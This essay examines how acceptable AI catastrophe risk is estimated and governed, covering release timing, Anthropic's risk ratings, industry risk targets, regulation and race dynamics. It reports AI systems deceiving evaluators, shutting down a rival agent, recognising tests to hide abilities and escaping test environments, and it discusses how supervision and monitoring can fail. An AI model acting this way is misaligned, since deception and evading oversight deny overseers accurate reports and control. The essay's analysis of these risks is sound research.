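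Almost nobody lives as if survival had absolute priority, with no benefit able to justify any risk of extinction, although that position would avoid having to name a rate for trading survival against other goods. Häggström points out that crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. He thinks the chance is greater than one in 10^30, but he still crosses streets. Some risks of extinction are evidently small enough to accept for an ordinary benefit, so survival and other goods must be comparable to some extent.

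But the comparison may not be exact. Suppose a health minister cannot decide whether a cure for malaria would justify a 0.01% risk of extinction. Someone adds a cure for hay fever to the offer, and the minister is still undecided. If the original benefit and risk were exactly equal in value, even a small improvement would have decided the minister in favour of the offer. Philosophers use this kind of case to argue that two options can be comparable without a precise rate of exchange. The minister could have a range of acceptable rates, much like the range of betting prices in Walley's theory.

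An implied rate of exchange between survival and other goods doesn't show that anyone has a right to make the trade. A two-year prison sentence for burglary in a sense sets a rate between stolen property and freedom, but offering to serve the two years gives nobody the right to burgle a house. Likewise, people who say that survival is "not for sale" may accept that it can be compared with other goods but deny that an AI company has the right to trade theirs away.

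### When tiny probabilities dominate

Counting future people can make the stakes so large that even a minute risk outweighs everything else. Häggström considers a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". If the loss also includes the 10^16 people who, on one of Bostrom's cautious estimates, could live on Earth in the future, the expected loss is 10 billion lives. Bostrom has much larger estimates for a future in which humanity settles other galaxies. With some of those, even a risk of one in 10^30 means an expected loss of trillions of lives, and the same reasoning would rule out even crossing a street.

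Bostrom described the problem in 2009 under the name "Pascal's mugging". A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, in return for an enormous reward the next day. Suppose the wallet holds $100 and Pascal thinks there is one chance in a billion that the mugger will keep his word. A promised reward worth $1 trillion has an expected value of $1,000, so Pascal should apparently pay. If Pascal lowers his estimate of the probability, the mugger can promise more.

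One remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. In the 18th century the French naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything below 1 in 10,000 as zero. This rule lets us refuse the mugger, but a company that ignored every risk below 1 in 10,000 could take about 1,050 risks of almost that size and reach a total risk of 10%. Any cut-off would have to apply to the total risk, not to each decision.

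A more basic difficulty is that ignoring small probabilities can mean turning down a long series of bargains that each look excellent. Suppose someone is certain to live one more happy year and can repeatedly swap what they have for a happy life ten times as long, at 99.9% of the previous probability. Each swap looks well worth making, but after 20,000 of them the person has about one chance in 500 million of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly die at once. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that every theory implies something implausible in such cases. Either people should take these reckless gambles, or they should refuse huge gains to avoid tiny reductions in probability, or A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

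None of this is a good reason to dismiss a 10% risk. For eight billion people, that risk means 800 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Ten percent is also a thousand times Buffon's cut-off, and even the superforecasters' 0.4% is 40 times as high. People buy insurance and wear seat belts because of much smaller risks. Häggström now considers future generations "an impractical detour" in the argument for action on AI, since the threat to people alive today is reason enough.

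The Pascalian worry can return when someone claims to reduce the risk by a tiny amount. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, a project that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9999999% saves 10 million expected lives, so it seems to do more good than almost any hospital. A sceptic can reasonably refuse to fund that project and still take the 10% risk seriously, because only the reduction is tiny.

### The value of waiting

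An expected-value calculation can favour releasing a model and still be a poor reason to release it immediately. Suppose a company's new model has either a 0.1% or a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company's researchers consider both equally likely. A successful release has a value of 1, a catastrophe −5, and never releasing the model 0.

On average the risk is 10.05%, so releasing the model now is worth

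0.8995 × 1 − 0.1005 × 5 ≈ 0.40

This is better than zero, but it combines two very different cases. The release is worth about 0.99 if the risk is 0.1%, but −0.20 if the risk is 20%, in which case the company should refuse it.

Now suppose the company can find out which risk is real by waiting a year, and that the delay reduces the gains from a successful release by a tenth. Half the time it will learn that the risk is 0.1% and release the model. The other half it will learn that the risk is 20% and hold it back, which is worth zero. Waiting is therefore worth

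0.5 × (0.999 × 0.9 − 0.001 × 5) + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.45

The company does better by waiting because it can still release the model next year but can't undo a catastrophe. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument about building on wilderness, which is also hard to reverse.

Waiting is valuable only if the information could change the decision. The table repeats the calculation for different costs of catastrophe.

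| Cost of a catastrophe | Release now | Wait a year, then choose | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 | Release now |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Wait |
| 50 | −4.13 | 0.42 | Wait |

If the harm from a catastrophe is valued at only 1, the company should release the model even at a 20% risk, and a year of research just delays the benefits. At 50, releasing the model now would be a very bad decision, but the research gives it an even chance of being safe enough to release next year. People who are eager for AI's benefits therefore have their own reason to support the research.

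The calculation also assumes that a year's work will certainly reveal the true risk. If it might not, waiting is the better choice only when the chance that it will is above about 64%. Häggström gives reasons to doubt that current tests would reveal the risk. Testers can't try every situation a model will meet, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Testing can itself be dangerous if the model is good at manipulating the people who test it.

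If he is right and the true risk can't be discovered, the calculation favours releasing the model immediately, since 0.40 is more than zero. Häggström draws the opposite conclusion because he thinks developers must show convincingly that the risk is small before they release anything. A company that can't determine the risk should therefore not release the model. Both conclusions rest on the same evidence, but they differ over who should bear the consequences when the risk is unknown.

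Developers have gone ahead without a firm answer before. During the Manhattan Project, three physicists studied whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The first atomic bomb test took place in July 1945. Häggström finds similar wording in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, where the company called the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and added that the risks needed more research. Neither decision led to catastrophe, but that doesn't show that either was sound, since the people responsible didn't know the outcome when they decided.

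Competition can remove much of the benefit of waiting. Suppose a less careful rival might release its own model first, with a risk of either 0.1% or 30%. That release would be worth only about 0.10 to the world. If the chance that the rival releases first is more than about one in seven, the careful company does better by releasing its model now, provided that this would stop the rival. Companies often argue this way, and Häggström replies that the argument explains reckless behaviour but doesn't excuse it. If five companies each believe that the other four are less careful, all five will release early. They would do better to agree to wait together, because each could then do the research without falling behind.

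Waiting can also last too long. Bostrom notes that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait for decades, and by then their successors may have their own reasons for delay. A company could reduce this danger by deciding in advance which test results would lead it to release the model and which to abandon it.

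## How AI companies and regulators set acceptable risk

A company has to settle how much risk it will accept before it can decide which test results would stop a release. No AI company appears to have published an official estimate of the probability of catastrophe, or a probability above which it would refuse to release a model. Hubinger gave his estimate as a personal view, introducing it with "I personally think", as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

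### "Very low" and "low"

The official risk ratings are expressed in words rather than numbers. Anthropic has published a series of them for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Models in use at the time | "Very low" |
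| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | "Very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | "Low" |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | "Low" |

The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). In April Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said it would have to speed up its safety work to keep risks low. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic raised its risk assessment by one level in August after tests in which Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing AI agent. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still support a rating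 of "very low".

These ratings describe the risk that a model will use its access to an organisation's systems in a way that makes serious harm more likely later, for example by falsifying safety research. They don't describe the chance of extinction. A reader also can't tell whether a step from "very low" to "low" means that the risk doubled or that it rose a hundredfold.

Some risk ratings rely on earlier ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated "very low", and showed no new worrying traits. It had skipped a new risk report for Opus 4.8 for similar reasons. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the evidence does not fully support the reassurance, partly because models may recognise when they are being tested and partly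 because Anthropic uses similar models as judges. If the first rating is wrong, the later ones that rely on it are probably wrong too.

### What goes into a rating

Anthropic (2026) says its risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The August report comes closest to doing so. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide on LessWrong, explains that Anthropic adds up the expected harm from three kinds of misalignment. For each kind, Anthropic considers how likely the problem is to exist, how much harm it would do, and how likely the company is to fail to prevent that harm.

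| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood that it exists | Expected harm | Likelihood that prevention fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since researchers have seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, and present in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, and present only in some situations | Rated together with harm | Low | Low |

The layout resembles Carlsmith's calculation, but it gives probabilities in words, which can't be multiplied. The middle row, for example, uses "very unlikely", which covers anything up to 10% on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale. If prevention would fail 40% of the time, the combined probability could be as high as 4% on that scale, but it would be 0.04% if "very unlikely" meant one in a thousand. A reader who finds 0.04% acceptable and 4% appalling can't tell from the words which is meant.

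The most important assumption is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight without getting caught. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe hidden misalignment and takes this as evidence that there is none. The strength of that evidence depends on how often monitoring would detect the misalignment if it existed. If the initial probability of hidden misalignment is 10% and monitoring would catch it nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 1%. If monitoring would catch it only one time in ten, the probability falls to about 9%.

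In Anthropic's account, safety depends on a chain of steps all going right, as Soares thought it should. Anthropic expects a misaligned model to attempt harm several times, sometimes where the company is watching. The company expects to notice at least one of those attempts and then stop the harm. If each of these four steps has a 90% chance of going as planned, all four will do so only 66% of the time.

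Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways its assessment could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that dangerous abilities may appear suddenly as models grow. The reader's guide calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy" but welcomes the attempt. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi also welcomed it. He had doubted the value of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed mistakes it could have kept quiet.

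### Who decides

Safety staff write these assessments, and senior bodies act on them. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, as of 2025 OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leadership and a board committee. Google DeepMind sent response plans to internal safety councils, and Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

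Personal judgement enters at the first stage. Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers of the 2025 pilot report, which rated the risk "very low". That rating is compatible with his 10% estimate, which is about future systems, but readers could not learn from the report what he thought about the decade ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

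Outside reviewers check some of this work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had far more access to private data. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but, unlike the company, thought its models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

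Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, replacing this approach with published safety goals and risk reports. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi lists the loss of unilateral commitments to slow down or stop among the complaints against the company. Anthropic says it can still choose to pause.

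*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by a lead author of the rewrite, argues that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI, accepts that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse. Both points are reasonable. The rewrite gave up less than it seems to, because the old wording never said what level of risk was acceptable, but that wording did commit the company to stopping at some level.

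In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. A safety case also needs a standard for what counts as acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk, but this definition doesn't explain what makes a risk unacceptable.

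A bad safety case can be worse than none. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and so missed the danger they were supposed to look for.

### Industries that use numbers

American regulators want the core of a nuclear reactor to suffer serious damage no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers estimate this core-damage frequency by listing the events that could start an accident and multiplying by the chance that each safety system fails. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 25 years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the plant will lose all power

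0.04 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 4 times in a million years

If one in ten generator failures has a cause that disables both generators, such as a flood, the figure rises to about 43 times in a million years. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami flooded the backup generators.

The inputs can be checked because plants regularly test their generators, pumps and valves and record each failure. The total can be roughly checked too, because the world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. At one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, there should have been about two. Cores melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three Fukushima reactors. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the total is three, and chance could easily explain the difference. If its three meltdowns count as independent accidents, the total is five, and the chance of at least that many would be only about 5%. The record can't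 confirm the target precisely, but it rules out a rate as low as one accident per million reactor-years.

Aircraft designers face a stricter limit. Any single failure that would destroy an airliner must be expected to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators based this figure on past accidents. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so these faults caused about one accident every 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has around 100 possible failures of this kind and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours.

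Testing cannot confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours, because engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to be 95% sure that the rate is lower than that. Instead, they test components and calculate the overall rate from the results. The fleet's accident record then shows whether the calculation is badly wrong. Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would react quickly to a faulty control system. Two crashes within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and showed that the assessment was wrong.

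AI developers have few records comparable to those of generator failures or airline accidents. Some now count small failures, such as an agent leaving its test environment, but each new model can have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so past counts may not apply to it. This is less of a problem for generators, because one designed in 1990 behaves much like one installed last year. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which a generator can't do. Airline regulators can use accident records to correct their mistakes, but the world might not survive an AI catastrophe to learn from it.

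### How much risk Britain tolerates

The UK's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, divides risks into three bands. It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as normally unacceptable. It regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

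Estimates of human extinction from AI can be placed on this scale because extinction would kill every member of the public. The table spreads each estimate evenly over the period it covers.

| Estimate | Chance per year | Band for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 10% in ten years | About 1 in 95 | Unacceptable |
| Median AI expert in the 2022 tournament, 3% by 2100 | About 1 in 2,600 | Unacceptable |
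| Median superforecaster in the same tournament, 0.4% by 2100 | About 1 in 19,500 | Tolerable if reduced as far as practicable |

None of the estimated risks would count as broadly acceptable. Even at the superforecaster's estimate, a British operator would have to show that it had done everything practicable to lower the risk.

The comparison favors AI because the bands treat each death separately. For accidents that kill at least 50 people at once, the British regulator suggests a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed eight billion people would be allowed at most once in 800 billion years. The regulator never meant its rule for such a case, and no measurement could show that a company had met that limit, so it would in practice be a ban.

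### Three in a million

Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, is said to have set a numerical limit on the acceptable risk of destroying the earth. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who published an interview with Compton in 1959, he had resolved to stop if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million. The calculation came out slightly lower, and the work went on.

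Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later denied that anyone had calculated such a probability. After a magazine article revived the story in the 1970s, he replied that ignition was simply impossible and had nothing to do with odds. The three physicists who studied the danger for the Manhattan Project, Teller among them, support him to some extent, because their report contains no probability. They compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always larger. (One of the effects that helps is Compton scattering, which Compton had discovered.)

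To turn their ratio of losses to gains into a probability, the physicists would have needed the chance that their calculation was wrong by more than the margin. American scientists made a similar error in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction.

In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how much the chance of a flawed safety argument matters when the estimated risk is very small. If an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk of catastrophe given that flaw is 1%, the possible flaw alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, or ten in a million. That is more than three times Compton's supposed limit. If the limit was real, a single calculation could hardly have shown that the risk was below it, however low the estimate.

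In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three colleagues proposed the term "Compton constant" for the probability that the race to build artificial general intelligence ends in humanity losing control of the earth. Tegmark argued that a company should have to calculate this probability before building superintelligence, and that agreement among several companies would create political pressure for shared safety rules. His own estimate is above 90%.

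He and his colleagues studied how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one, using games in which one side tries to deceive or outwit the other. They measured ability with Elo ratings, as chess players do. A player rated 400 points below an opponent normally wins about one game in 11. With that gap between the supervisor and the stronger AI, they estimated that supervision would succeed 52% of the time in a debate but only about 10% in a search for hidden flaws in code. Both estimates assume that developers use the best chain of intermediate supervisors.

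This is better than a guess because other researchers can repeat the games. But using the games to estimate the risk of a catastrophe requires further assumptions about how large the gap would be and what a system that escaped supervision would do. Teller and his colleagues could show that the fire would go out at any temperature, but nobody has a theory of AI that could similarly rule out a catastrophe or show that one would happen.

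### What European law requires

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most advanced models and requires signatories to always assess four risks, including loss of control.

Signatories must state in advance how they will decide whether each risk is acceptable, and justify the method. Normally they must define measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do, and include at least one tier the model hasn't reached. They must also leave a safety margin. If a risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk and reassessed it.

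The code does not set an acceptable level of risk. In effect, the EU leaves that decision to the companies it regulates, though officials can question their reasons. Signatories must estimate how probable and how severe a harm is, but they may use a percentage, a score or a word such as "moderate", so a company could satisfy the rule with ratings much like Anthropic's.

OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the European code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The Californian law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, but it also sets no maximum probability. This leaves each AI company to decide what probability is acceptable, as if a nuclear regulator let each power company choose its own core-damage frequency.

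### When safety work pays for more capability

If a company did set an acceptable level of risk, it could treat that level as a risk budget, using better safety methods to build more powerful systems at the same risk.

Let C be the capability a laboratory chooses and S the amount of safety work available to it. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is

1 − C²/S

so that risk rises with capability and falls with safety work. The laboratory gets nothing from a catastrophe, so it maximises the chance of survival times capability:

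(1 − C²/S) × C = C − C³/S

The best choice is where a little more capability adds as much through its usefulness as it takes away through extra risk. Setting the slope to zero gives

1 − 3C²/S = 0, so C = √(S/3)

Putting this back into the first formula gives a survival chance of 1 − 1/3, or 2/3, whatever the value of S. A laboratory that does four times as much safety work will build a system twice as capable and still face a one-in-three chance of catastrophe.

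The result doesn't depend on this particular curve. If survival falls exponentially, as e^(−C/S), the laboratory chooses C = S and survival stays at 37%. But both versions assume that a world without dangerous AI is worth nothing to the laboratory. Plenty of useful AI carries no risk of extinction, so it makes more sense to let C measure only the capability beyond that safe level, and to add a constant k for the value of surviving with safe AI alone. The laboratory then maximises (1 − C²/S) × (C + k), and chooses

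C = (√(k² + 3S) − k) / 3

The table gives the risk of catastrophe that results.

| Safety work S | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 17% | 3% |
| 12 | 33% | 24% | 7% |
| 48 | 33% | 28% | 15% |

A laboratory that values the safe world more takes much less risk. For such a laboratory, however, more safety work surprisingly raises the risk. When safety methods are poor, it hardly goes beyond safe AI. Better methods make it worthwhile to go further and risk losing the safe world.

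Real laboratories probably offset only part of their safety gains. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers with seat belts and similar equipment would drive more dangerously and cancel the benefit, but later studies mostly found that seat belts save lives. The model also assumes that extra capability is always useful and available. If the technology or a law keeps the laboratory from going beyond C = 1, raising S from 3 to 300 cuts the risk from 33% to 0.33%. A company that uses every safety improvement to build a more capable AI gets no safer, so safety research does the most good when something also limits capability.

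### Firms in a race

Competition changes the choice again, even when the firms are equally careful. Suppose the first firm to build artificial general intelligence earns 100 if nothing goes wrong. There is a 50% chance of a catastrophe, in which every firm loses 150, including those that didn't cause it.

- Winning is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25.
- Losing to a rival is worth 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 150 = −75.

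Both firms would be better off if nobody built it, since that is worth zero. But each prefers −25 to −75, so if either expects the other to build it, both will race.

Economists have modeled this in more detail, with firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the resulting system is more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though each expects success to leave it worse off. Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it also makes the technology more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

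Regulators in the model have several options, such as merging firms, restricting their resources, helping them make binding promises, or having a cautious public developer enter the race. Each works only under some conditions. Mergers would also concentrate a great deal of power, which this kind of model doesn't count as a drawback.

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors", so what the company will do depends partly on what its rivals do. It is understandable for one firm to adjust its risk limit in response to competitors, but if every firm does so, their limits will tend towards that of the least careful firm.

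### Permits to endanger the world

An older proposal on LessWrong would deal with competition by capping total risk and letting people trade permits, as governments already do with carbon dioxide. Each person alive in 2016 would receive a "risk contract" allowing them to create a 10^−15 chance of destroying the world, and anyone who wanted to run a dangerous experiment would have to buy enough contracts from others. With about 7.4 billion people, the total allowance would have been about seven in a million, roughly twice Compton's limit.

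An AI that builds other AIs would have to share its risk allowance with them. Suppose each generation passes half of its allowance to the next, and halving a system's risk takes one unit of safety work. The tenth generation then needs 10 units and the twentieth needs 20. The total over n generations is n(n + 1)/2, or 210 units for 20 generations. This is encouraging because each generation needs only one unit more than the last, but it assumes that halving the risk never gets harder.

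Readers raised several objections, including that adding up repeated risks overstates the total. If someone plays Russian roulette seven times with a six-chambered revolver, spinning the cylinder each time, the risks add up to 7/6, which is more than certain death, but the real chance of dying is 72%. The difference hardly matters for small risks.

The same critic argued that a risk allowance should be renewed over time, since a risk that people survived did no harm. This is true in hindsight, but a developer allowed a new 1% risk of catastrophe every year would have a 63% chance of causing one within a century, so an allowance meant to limit the total risk can't be renewed.

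The measurement problem is much harder to answer. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending the world the way inspectors measure a tonne of carbon dioxide. The proposal's author replied that a reliable upper bound would be enough, as when rocket engineers work out how many spare computers a rocket needs. A critic responded by citing Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund with two Nobel laureates among its partners. It had calculated its risks carefully and still lost more than $4 billion in a few months in 1998. The danger came from outside its models, and confidence in those models had encouraged it to borrow more.

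Trading risk permits would give companies more reason to press assessors for lower estimates. If a permit for a 0.1% risk cost $1 billion, cutting an estimate from 1% to 0.5% would save a company $5 billion. Carbon traders can't negotiate quantities down in this way because carbon is measured by weight.

### Why state a number anyway

Some people have suggested that each AI company should at least publish its leaders' view of the risk. A company might put the chance that AI kills more than a billion people at 10%, for example, and the chance that its own systems do so within five years at 3%. Customers and regulators might punish a company for its honesty if it published such a figure while its rivals went on calling the danger exaggerated, but Amodei has given figures of up to 25% in interviews, and Anthropic does not seem to have lost much business over them.

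Hickman gives the best reason to publish numbers, which is that words can hide disagreement. Two reviewers might be about to sign a report that rates a risk "low" when one means 1 in 50 and the other means 1 in 50,000. Writing down their numbers would show them the gap before the release, even if neither number was accurate.

They also make it possible to set a threshold before anyone knows whether a valuable product will cross it. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended a compromise in which companies would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that to choose which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would rely mainly on the capabilities, because they are easier to test. That seems sensible, since a mistaken probability would do less damage than if a release depended on it directly.

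A threshold helps only if it stays fixed. Anthropic's August report lists changes since February to two of its thresholds, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The company disclosed both changes, and there may be good reasons for them. But one of these thresholds was defined in words, which is partly why METR's reviewers could argue about whether the models had crossed it. If a threshold were a number, readers could at least see whether a change had raised or lowered it.

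Companies could also publish probabilities for events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as an agent escaping its test environment within six months or outside researchers finding a serious flaw that internal tests missed. After a few dozen forecasts, anyone could score a company's accuracy. A good score wouldn't show that the company was right about extinction, but if events it gave a 1% chance happened 10% of the time, it would no longer deserve trust when it called the risk of extinction low.
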